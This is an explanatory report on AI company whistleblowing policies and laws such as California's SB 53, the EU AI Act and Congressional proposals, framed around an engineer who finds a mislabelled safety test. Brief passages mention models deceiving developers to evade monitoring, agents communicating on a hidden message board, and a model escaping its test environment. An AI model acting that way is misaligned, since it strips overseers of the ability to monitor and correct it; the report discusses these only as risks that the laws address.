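Nobody knows the true rate of harassment at the factories, so the trial shows that workers reported more, but not exactly how accurate their reports were. The consequences of a report were also mild, because executives received only the overall results. *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (VoxDev, 2023) suggests that a company could respond to such noisy evidence by sending a manager on a training course, but would have to investigate further before firing anyone.

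Garbling doesn't work for a detailed report like the engineer's. She couldn't plausibly claim that the computer had written it, because a computer can't invent a convincing log with the right version number. A "yes" alone, which the computer could invent, wouldn't tell anyone which test to rerun. Switching answers also gives little protection in a group of three. If the head of testing knows that one of the three complained, there is a 64% chance (0.8²) that the computer left the other two answers unchanged and hers is the only "yes".

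### Lies, overload, leaks and lost conversations

Protections for honest reporters also protect people who make false accusations. Chassang and Zehnder found that false accusations caused a small but persistent bias in their experiments. Boudreau and colleagues looked for the same problem in Bangladesh, where an ambitious worker might accuse a supervisor to get his job. If this were happening, workers with enough schooling for promotion should have responded most to the switching, but the researchers found no consistent pattern. Companies can also choose responses that give false accusers less to gain, such as sending the supervisor on a training course rather than removing him. Motive hardly matters for a technical report, because even if the engineer loathes the head of testing, anyone can confirm in a few minutes that the version label is wrong.

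Guardians handle only about 25 cases each per year on average (38,000 cases among 1,500 guardians), though overload is a reasonable fear because the total has increased more than fivefold in seven years. An AI company with a few thousand staff could probably afford enough people to read every report. It would have more trouble finding people who understand the technical ones, and may have to release a senior researcher from other work to read them.

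The identity of someone who raises a concern is hard to keep secret. The company can store names separately from reports and record who opens each file, but an investigator still has to ask questions, and the questions can reveal the source. It is better to explain this to that person than to promise anonymity that the company can't provide.

The last objection is that a formal channel may replace ordinary conversation. A manager who would once have looked at the log might tell the engineer to file a report instead, and she might hesitate to mention a small doubt if doing so creates a case number. Martin, Chew and Dixon-Woods (2018), in *Senior stakeholder views on policies to foster a culture of openness*, interviewed 51 senior figures in and around the NHS, who recognised that procedures would not be enough without a change of culture. Boeing's staff preferred to raise concerns with their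 managers even though they had a dedicated system. The FAA's panel accepted that this could work and asked Boeing to record what managers heard. If the manager writes the record, and it takes him a minute, the engineer can still raise her doubt in conversation.

### A route for the wrong test record

The engineer finds the label ten working days before the launch, and a rerun takes about five. A suitable route might work like this:

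1. **Day 1:** She shows the log to the head of testing, who enters the concern in a register and attaches the log. If she would rather not go to him, she can give it directly to a safety reviewer. The entry automatically holds the release, but no other work.
2. **Day 1:** The testing team starts the rerun without waiting for anyone to agree that it is necessary.
3. **Day 2:** The head of testing either agrees with her or writes down why he thinks the old result still holds. If he does neither, the case goes to the safety reviewer automatically.
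4. **Day 4:** The reviewer, whose pay doesn't depend on the launch, decides whether the hold should stay and gives both of them the reasons.
5. **Day 6:** If either of them appeals, a board member with an independent technical adviser makes the final decision.

Even a dispute that goes through every step ends about when the rerun does, so the launch could still happen on time. A rerun started only after the final decision would finish on day 11, after the planned launch. Starting early may waste some computing time, but basing the decision on a test of the right model is worth it.

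The company shouldn't promise the engineer anonymity, since only three people have opened the log. It can have the reviewer check version labels before every launch, so that checking them before this one doesn't point to her. It can also ask someone outside her department to approve any change to her pay, rating or assignments over the next year. Boeing had reorganised the management of the employees who check its aircraft on the FAA's behalf, partly to protect them from interference, but the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings.

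A garbled survey could then help the company estimate how many people don't use the route. Once a year, it could ask its 500 technical staff whether they had seen anyone use a test result for the wrong version of a model. If 24% of the recorded answers were "yes", the true figure would be about 5%, or 25 people. Several of them might have seen the same mistake, but if the register contained only one report, the company would have good reason to look for unreported mistakes.

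## What channels do AI companies provide, and how do they rate?

At OpenAI, the engineer with the mislabelled test would have to work out whether she was reporting misconduct or an AI safety concern. The company's *Raising Concerns Policy*, revised in January (OpenAI, 2026), sets deadlines for answering reports of misconduct but none for safety concerns. Most other AI companies haven't published their rules, so she couldn't read them before taking a job there.

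### OpenAI's separate tracks for misconduct and safety

Misconduct at OpenAI means breaking a law, a regulation or a company policy, or endangering people's health and safety at work. Staff can report it to their manager, Compliance, Human Resources (HR), Legal, the security investigators or an anonymous hotline called the Integrity Line. The process then runs roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
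2. After checking for conflicts of interest, it assigns the case to a team, usually from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. An investigator collects documents, interviews people and works out whether anyone broke a rule.
4. The investigator agrees the outcome, including any discipline, with the appropriate manager.
5. The person who made the report gets an update within 30 days, barring unusual circumstances, and hears when the case closes.

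If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may also notify the Audit Committee of its board.

OpenAI defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith worry that its technology could harm customers or society. Its examples include gaps in the launch process and failures to follow its safety framework, so the wrong label probably counts as one. OpenAI wants people to raise such concerns during ordinary work, because judging them takes a lot of context, but anyone can escalate one to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time. Compliance then consults experts. It may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or pass it to senior leaders, an internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI doesn't consider this a formal investigation. It promises to say when the review is over but sets no deadline.

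The engineer might therefore not hear back until after the launch. The deadlines would apply if she alleged that someone had intentionally broken a safety policy, because that counts as misconduct. This gives her an incentive to accuse the head of testing of misconduct when she only wants a rerun. OpenAI has a good reason to separate the tracks, since most disagreements about safety involve no wrongdoing and looking for a culprit would waste everyone's time, but it could still set deadlines for both.

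OpenAI's policy defines retaliation fairly broadly. It includes subtle forms, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". OpenAI needs some exception like this so that managers can still give bad reviews to people who have filed reports, but a vindictive manager could describe retaliation in the same terms.

OpenAI opened the Integrity Line in April 2024 and runs it around the clock. Compliance can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, and OpenAI says it has no access to metadata that would identify them. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) also forbade staff from trying to find out who an anonymous reporter was. The main text of the 2026 version doesn't repeat this ban, though another company rule may cover it. An explicit ban would help the engineer, because if only three people had opened the log, staff might be able to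 identify her without metadata.

OpenAI also distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets. Staff can go to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company first. Otherwise, confidentiality agreements still bind current and former employees. The engineer could show the log to California's attorney general, for example, but not to a journalist or an outside testing group. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. A spokesperson quoted in Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* said they had mishandled information "outside established company procedures", which the researchers dispute. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have also cited trade secrets when lobbying against laws that contain whistleblower protections.

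### Anthropic's channel for breaches of its own framework

Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy in December 2025, but it covers only suspected breaches of the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other policies, which Anthropic had not published, cover illegal conduct and other wrongdoing. Staff can report a breach anonymously through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. Reports about the officer go to Anthropic's president.

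Kaplan, unlike the staff of a general hotline, would understand the engineer's log immediately and could presumably order a rerun that afternoon. But as a founder, he also has more to gain from a successful launch than almost anyone else at the company.

Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for staff: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services and a forum for general concerns and suggestions. Staff can therefore raise doubts that aren't about a breach, although Anthropic describes only the channel for breaches as anonymous.

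What counts as a breach depends on what the framework promises. The wrong label is a possible breach if the framework requires a test of the final model, but it would stop being one if Anthropic dropped that requirement. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of the framework abandoned unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't give enough assurance about the risk. If Calvin is right, an employee who thinks Anthropic should stop for that reason can no longer cite such a commitment. Anthropic describes the governance commitments in its current framework as similar to those in the previous one, which included anonymous reporting of breaches to the officer and protection from retaliation.

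AIWI gives Anthropic credit for publishing its policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. Anthropic also promised to check compliance through monitoring and through internal and external reviews, which no other frontier AI company had publicly done.

### What the companies told a survey

Google DeepMind and xAI have not published full policies, but they answered a questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies. FLI uses the answers in its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on many aspects of safety. FLI's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) gives replies from OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The Chinese company Z.ai declined to answer this part of the questionnaire.

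The table uses OpenAI's 2026 policy, AIWI's account of Anthropic's policy, AIWI's transparency ratings for the last row, and the survey for everything else.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Managers, Compliance, HR, Legal, security or the hotline | The Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president if the report is about the officer | Compliance, Legal, HR, an ethics officer, a board member or an outside party | Managers, HR or Legal |
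| Anonymity | Yes, with two-way messages | Yes, through NAVEX | Yes, with technical safeguards | Yes, but no specified safeguards |
| Scope | Misconduct and any good-faith safety concern | Breaches of the safety framework (other policies unpublished) | Illegal acts, framework breaches, other safety concerns, pressure on staff and misleading outsiders | Illegal acts |
| Protection | Bans retaliation, including subtle forms | Has penalties for retaliation and a procedure for investigating it | Names seven forms of retaliation, including blacklisting | Names no specific forms |
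| Feedback | Misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety: no deadline | No answer in the survey | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | No deadlines |
| Regular outcome data | None | None | None | None |

Google DeepMind's answers are the best of the four, and on deadlines it chose the highest option FLI offered. But the engineer has only two weeks before the launch, so a final answer on day 90 would reach her nearly 11 weeks after it. FLI's scale seems to suit investigations of past misconduct better than upcoming decisions.

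Outsiders also can't check most of what Google DeepMind says. It told FLI that its policy is public, but it pointed to Google's general code of conduct, which AIWI doesn't count as a published whistleblowing policy. The company also has several internal policies. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three. The evaluators may have looked at different documents from those Google DeepMind had in mind, or Google may have improved since.

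xAI's answers changed a lot in a few months. In July 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute that HR ran its system, that investigations needed management's approval and that staff couldn't report anonymously. By November it reported independent investigations and anonymous reporting. But in July it had also said that its policy covered credible safety concerns that broke no rule, and in November it ticked only violations of the law. On the November answers, an employee worried that a chatbot might help someone build a biological weapon would apparently have to find a law that the company was breaking. xAI may have rewritten its policy, or a different person may have filled in the form. Publishing the policy would settle the question.

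OpenAI's answers show a similar problem. When FLI asked about protection for staff who disclose concerns outside the company, giving journalists and civil-society groups as examples of recipients, OpenAI said it fully protected such staff. But the note it added mentions only government agencies, and its published policy offers no general protection for going to the press. On another question, all four companies claimed the highest level of independence for their investigators, so the answers don't distinguish between them.

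Meta is missing from the table because it has published only fragments of its policy. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, neither Meta nor Google's parent company, Alphabet, answered questions about publishing more. Microsoft appears in neither FLI's survey answers nor AIWI's ratings. In its code of ethics, the Chinese company Alibaba mentions whistleblower rules and tells staff to report to a compliance officer, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

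### AIWI's ratings

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 35 other signatories, including legal scholars, whistleblowing organisations and former AI company staff, began a campaign called Publish Your Policies. AIWI's *AI Companies* sets out three levels of transparency:

- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy and gives a contact address.
- **Level 1:** it publishes the policy, including who can report what, who investigates and how it protects people.
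- **Level 2:** it also publishes evidence of how well the system works.

When the campaign began, five of the six companies that AIWI rates were at Level 0, and only OpenAI was at Level 1. Anthropic then published a partial policy, leaving Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral as the only ones without a published policy. None of the six had reached Level 2. One company, which AIWI hasn't named, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

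These ratings measure openness and nothing else. A company could reach Level 2 by publishing figures that showed widespread retaliation.

AIWI and a group of experts also compared an early, three-page version of OpenAI's policy with international standards and sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it was already working on a revision, which came to 13 pages. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) finds that the new version wholly or partly meets eight of the 13 recommendations, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical, and calls it the most comprehensive policy from any frontier AI company. AIWI's main complaints are that staff have no stated way to appeal, that Compliance may not be independent of Legal, HR and executives, and that the promises may not be legally enforceable.

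AIWI seems slightly too generous about the deadlines. It counts them among the critical improvements, but the policy sets them only for misconduct, while the people most likely to consult an AI whistleblowing group are presumably worried about safety.

### Scores for safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a quotation and a reason for each score. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

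The 12 companies' overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Eight companies scored 10% or less on risk culture, and provisions for speaking up varied widely. The companies also promised little independent oversight. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior executive responsible for risk and three others, including Microsoft, scored 25%, but the median was zero. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

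Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall, three times the median. On governance, which includes risk culture, it would score 75%, against a median of 20%. A company can improve its governance by adopting practices its rivals have already published, whereas testing a model for dangers that nobody has seen before may need new science.

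Stelling and colleagues checked whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it, so the low scores don't mean that companies do only a fifth of what they should. Siméon Campos, one of the study's co-authors, also led the work on the risk management framework that the criteria come from, so companies lost marks for leaving out what SaferAI thinks they should write down. A company may also have made its commitments elsewhere. OpenAI's rules on speaking up, for example, are mainly in its separate policy on raising concerns.

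METR, the research organisation that helped to analyse the Hugging Face break-in, reviewed Anthropic in October 2026. It questioned the methods of the company's risk report but agreed that the risk was low, as thezvi notes. The review assessed the danger from Anthropic's models rather than its channels for raising concerns, and a company with fairly safe models could still ignore employees who object to how it tests them.

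### Whether staff know and trust the channels

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier AI companies and concluded that a large share didn't know about their company's whistleblowing system or didn't understand it. Some suspected that reporting would achieve nothing, or was even a trap. At least one former insider said that managers were automatically notified when someone took the training on how to report. If so, a cautious employee might avoid the training, even if she thought she might someday need to report something.

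AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* says that conversations with staff left the campaign's organisers with an "okay" impression of at least one company.

Some of the distrust may be justified. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays rewards for tips. About 75% of the people who received rewards had first reported the problem to their employer, as had 95% of the people in documented retaliation cases. These are different groups, but if both figures described the same population, people who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation ((95 ÷ 5) ÷ (75 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3). The gap may have more to do with being identified than with anything wrong with internal channels, because an employer can't easily punish someone who went straight to the SEC if it doesn't know who that was.

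The National Whistleblower Center, an American non-profit, nevertheless advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest. This makes sense for someone accusing the chief executive of fraud, but it would be poor advice for the engineer, who has two weeks and needs a colleague to rerun a test. AIWI recommends talking to an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious.

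AIWI's survey, developed with Coventry University, could provide figures on how these channels rate, but the results haven't been published yet. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies, and respondents don't have to name their employer, so the results may not help an engineer who is choosing between job offers. To screen out impostors, the survey includes questions about trivial details that only insiders would know. AIWI promises to collect no metadata, but says elsewhere on the same page that it monitors metadata about how people complete the survey. It should probably explain what this means, since the people it most wants to hear from will read the details.

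### The figures that would say more

A company can get full marks in a rating based on documents even if nobody uses its policy. University of Manchester's *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* describes an interview study in which engineers said that raising concerns harmed them professionally. The researchers use the term "compliance theatre" for organisations that signal a commitment to ethics without consistently acting on it.

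Figures on how people use a channel and what happens to them afterwards are harder to fake. AIWI suggests several such figures. Another, drawn from the engineer's case, is the share of reports answered in time.

| Figure | What it would show | Why it could mislead by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Whether anyone uses the channel | A rise can mean more trust or more problems |
| Share answered before the decision they concern | Whether answers come in time to matter | A fast answer can be a careless one |
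| Share upheld | Whether reports lead to anything | Reviewers may reject good reports, or staff may send weak ones |
| Share of reporters who leave within a year | Whether speaking up costs people their jobs | Some would have left anyway |
| Share of staff who know of the channel and trust it | Whether people would use it | The most frightened may not answer |

Most of these figures need a baseline. Suppose 60 people at an AI company file reports in a year, and 15% of staff normally leave each year. About nine of the 60 would leave even if reporting made no difference. If 24 left, the company would need to explain why so many did, whatever its policy promised.

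None of the major AI companies regularly publishes figures like these, according to AIWI. Elsewhere, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study published statistics on whistleblowing cases, mostly in their annual reports, and England's NHS publishes figures on its guardians' cases.

AI companies could object to publishing the number of reports on privacy grounds, because if a company received only five in a year, colleagues might recognise the people behind them. This is a better argument than calling the number a trade secret, which isn't reasonable. To protect privacy, a company could combine several years of reports, or let an outside reviewer see the details and publish only the conclusions. Anthropic has done something like this on a small scale. AIWI says the company informally provided information on how staff used its channel during an earlier review with METR.

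## What does the law require, and whom does it protect?

A company's promise not to punish the engineer protects her better if a court would enforce it. Ordinary whistleblower law may not help, because it mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision about an AI model may break no law. California's general statute, for example, protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe she is reporting a violation of a law or regulation. If no law requires a company to test the final copy of its model, an employee who reports that it didn't has no violation to point to. The Right to Warn letter raised this problem in 2024. Lawmakers have since narrowed the gap by making some unsafe conduct illegal and by protecting some warnings about danger whether or not anyone broke a law.

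### What California's SB 53 covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, imposes duties on AI developers and protects workers. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

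SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If the developer breaks the framework, or makes a materially false statement about complying with it, the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So if the engineer's company has promised in its framework to test the final model, the wrong label is evidence of a violation. The law excuses a false statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. After her warning, managers who had seen her log would struggle to use that defence for a published summary claiming that the final model had passed.

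SB 53 also protects an employee who reports that the company's work creates a catastrophic risk, and with it a "specific and substantial danger" to the public, even if the company is breaking no law. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident in which it does one of three things:

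- It gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The engineer's test was about biological weapons, so it fits the first of these. Many serious concerns fit none of them. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in separate conversations, the deaths wouldn't count because they wouldn't come from a single incident. Racial bias of the kind Devin Kim says he reported at xAI doesn't count either, and xAI dismissed him before the law took effect. SB 53 also excludes risks from lawful federal government activity, so it would do little for staff who object to military uses of a model.

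### Who is a covered employee?

SB 53 gives these rights only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of *critical safety incidents*. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The engineer almost certainly qualifies because she tests models for dangerous abilities.

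A colleague on the training team who noticed the same label might not qualify. The general statute would still protect her if she reported a violation of the law, including SB 53, but not if she reported a danger that was lawful. This limit is odd because the first person to see a problem often has a job other than safety. The OpenAI staff who found the agents' message board in June 2026 were responding to what looked like an ordinary security alert, and it isn't clear whether all of them would have qualified.

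A covered employee has protection for telling any of four recipients:

- a person with authority over her;
- another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem;
- California's attorney general;
- a federal authority.

Journalists and outside testing organisations are not on the list.

### The anonymous channel and the courts

Large developers must also give covered employees a reasonable internal process for reporting anonymously. Every month, the company has to update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it has to share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report. That should help with structural secrecy, because a middle manager can't lawfully keep such a report from the board for long. But the engineer has only two weeks, and a company could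 launch the model before its monthly update is due.

Employees may use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger or violation. They are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for that belief, which is a higher standard. Someone with an honest but poorly supported hunch may therefore be entitled to report it anonymously but have no protection under SB 53 if the company identifies her. The engineer has a log, so she should meet both standards.

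If the company dismisses her, SB 53 requires her to show only that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. If the judge thinks there is a 60% chance that it would have, the company would probably lose on this point, although it would win under the usual civil standard, where more likely than not is enough. The higher standard could decide cases in which the employer says it dismissed her for mishandling information, she says it was for her warnings, and both accounts are plausible.

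The court can award her legal fees if she wins. It can also issue a temporary order against the retaliation while the case continues, and an appeal doesn't suspend that order. The judge must consider how the company's conduct might frighten other staff when deciding whether to issue one. A quick order is especially valuable to the engineer's colleague on a visa, who would have to leave the country soon after losing her job. In the earlier example, she would speak up if her expected loss fell by a tenth, and a modest chance of a quick order might reduce it that much. But she would have to know that such an order was possible, which is presumably why SB 53 requires companies to display a notice of these rights or send one to covered staff every year.

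### Illinois, Connecticut and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copies most of the employee provisions in California's SB 53, including the definition of a covered employee, and adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Both laws require the anonymous channel and monthly updates, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) presents these as going beyond California's approach. SB 315 is weaker in one respect, because it gives individuals no right to sue over violations and omits California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary orders. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the bill also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to bar retaliation for good-faith reports of violations, so an employee may be able to sue under that Act instead.

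Illinois will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with full access to the test records could find the wrong label without the engineer having to report it.

The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) took effect in October. Large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up an anonymous reporting channel, and must give people who report concerns "reasonable" rather than monthly updates. The act's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include a model evading its developer's control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about every minute, so the attorney general's power to seek a court order is probably the greater deterrent.

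New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, contains no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. But New York's general whistleblower law is unusually broad. Nixon Peabody's *New York expands protections for whistleblowers* (2021) explains that it covers employees who reasonably believe that their employer's conduct breaks the law or poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. It isn't limited to staff who manage risk, and it also protects independent contractors, according to JD Supra. Employees must normally try to tell their employer before going to a public body. Hogan Lovells' *New York dramatically expands whistleblower protection law with sweeping amendments* lists exceptions, including when an employee reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows about the violation and won't correct it. New York may therefore protect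 more employees of AI companies than California does.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale harms from those models. An employee who reports a company's failure to do so is therefore reporting a breach of the law. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act breaches since 2 August 2026. Before then, people who reported a breach mostly had to rely on confidentiality for protection.

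The Directive applies through each member state's law. It protects employees, self-employed workers, and people who work for contractors and suppliers. They can report inside the company or to an authority. They can also go public in limited circumstances, for example if an authority fails to act in time or the danger is imminent. The Directive's definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, which slightly widens the protection for people with unusual cases.

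The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, runs its own online channel for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to anyone with a professional connection to a provider of such models. People can send documents in any EU language, stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* distinguishes the whistleblower tool from a separate one for complaints. The AI Office should report back on what it has done within three months, or six in exceptional cases, so the tool is better suited to concerns that need a long investigation than to urgent ones, such as a launch two weeks away.

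An engineer in San Francisco could apparently use the tool, but doing so might be risky. The Directive is unlikely to help her if her employer dismisses her in California, and SB 53 protects disclosures to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, not to a foreign regulator.

### Measure 8.3

The EU also addresses culture directly. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign promise to promote a "healthy risk culture". The Code gives seven examples of indicators:

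1. Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the company's safety framework to staff.
2. Staff can communicate clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
3. Staff who assess and reduce risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias.
4. Anonymous surveys find that staff feel comfortable raising concerns, know the channels and understand the framework.
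5. Staff actively use the internal channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.
6. The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy for them to find.
7. The company doesn't retaliate against workers who give authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true.

The fourth and fifth indicators are the most useful because they concern results rather than documents. The seventh covers any worker and any systemic risk, so it would protect someone who reported a danger that broke no law. But it is an example of good practice rather than a right the worker could enforce in court.

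OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains this measure, and Meta declined to sign. The sixth indicator lists publishing a policy on a website as one way to make it easy to find, but Google DeepMind and xAI have kept theirs private.

### Proposals in Congress

No federal law specifically protects AI employees who raise safety concerns. The main proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five senators from both parties. It would protect workers, including independent contractors, who report security vulnerabilities in AI systems or an "AI violation". Under the bill, a violation includes failing to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to the public, so the danger need not be illegal. According to LegisLetter's *S.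 1792*, workers could report concerns to Congress, the Justice Department or their own boss, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay.

As of June 2026, LegisLetter showed no progress on the bill since the Senate referred it to its health and labour committee on the day it was introduced. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

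The main AI bill in the House is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 with Democratic support. Its discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), included whistleblower protections. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), covers transparency, audits and incident reporting but doesn't mention whistleblowers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that another bill, the American Leadership in AI Act, would include support for whistleblowers.

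The FRONTIER Act could also weaken existing protections. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that it would replace the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If SB 53's duty to follow a published framework disappeared, the engineer could no longer report a breach of the framework as a violation of SB 53, even if the state's ban on retaliation survived. She would have to show a specific and substantial danger, which is harder. In November, co-sponsor Lori Trahan outlined a revision that would keep state laws that are more protective. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), she hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

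Democrats will control Congress from January, but in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AP expects them to struggle, partly because President Trump resists anything that could hinder the AI industry.

### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. It does not set up a channel for staff concerns or protect the people who raise them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board.

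The accord could still help the engineer indirectly. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the internal team is supposed to ensure the company deals with any problem the team identifies, and the board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor. If she told the team about the label, her warning could reach the board without going through the head of testing. But the accord gives her no right to contact the team and no remedy if her manager punishes her for doing so.

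### Three people with a concern

The table covers three people. The first is the engineer, and the second is a contractor, hired for three months to run the same tests, who finds the same label. The third is a researcher who helps train models and thinks the next training run is too dangerous, although the company is complying with every law. Each column assumes the person works in the place named in its heading.

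| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Engineer** | Protected for telling her manager, a covered colleague who can fix the problem, the attorney general or a federal authority | Protected for telling a supervisor, and then a public body, if she reasonably believes there is a violation or a specific danger | Protected for reporting a breach of the AI Act internally or to an authority |
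| **Contractor** | Probably not protected by SB 53 | Protected on the same terms as the engineer | Protected on the same terms as the engineer |
| **Researcher** | Protected only if managing these risks is part of his job and the danger is specific | Protected if he reasonably believes the danger is substantial and specific | Protected only if he has reason to think the run breaches the AI Act |

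The engineer is in the strongest position, largely because her evidence is simple and her company made a promise about testing. If the company had promised nothing, she would have to argue that releasing an untested model was a specific and substantial danger, and her manager would reply that the earlier copy had passed.

The contractor could send California's attorney general the same log, but SB 53 refers only to employees, so it probably wouldn't stop the company from ending his contract. Legislators could have included him. HB 3506, a separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly, counted contractors, subcontractors and even unpaid advisers as employees if they worked on critical risks. There is a good case for covering them, because AI companies use outside testers partly to find what their own staff miss.

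The researcher would have difficulty showing that the danger is "specific". If he says that advanced AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a court may treat this as an opinion about the whole industry. He would have a better case if he could show that the previous model had repeatedly escaped its test environment and that the company planned to train a stronger one with the same safeguards. SB 53 covers risks from developing a model as well as releasing it, so he wouldn't have to wait for a launch. But he trains models rather than managing their risks, so in California he may have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law, however good his evidence.

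### Secrets, security and good faith

AI companies have reasons to resist broader protection. A test log can reveal how a company trains its models, and a record of testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons may contain information that would help someone build such a weapon. An employee might also be wrong about the danger, or use a safety concern as cover for selling secrets to a rival.

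Most of these worries apply much more to public leaks than to confidential reports to a regulator. The California Legislature exempted covered employees' reports from the state's public records law and required officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before passing a report to other parts of government. The engineer can also limit what she reveals, because she needs to show only the version label and can leave out the model's answers about pathogens.

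Federal law already reflects part of this argument. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to a person who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. The researcher doesn't suspect a violation, so this immunity doesn't protect him.

Advocates want the law to protect honest warnings about risk as well as reports of wrongdoing. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* argues that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements deter people from coming forward, and announces that 22 groups had backed Senator Grassley's bill. In a statement from the Office of Senator Coons (2025), Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation says that employees have first-hand knowledge of practices that may endanger the public. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses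 the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes SB 53's secure channel and its notices of employees' rights, but considers the law's protections inadequate.

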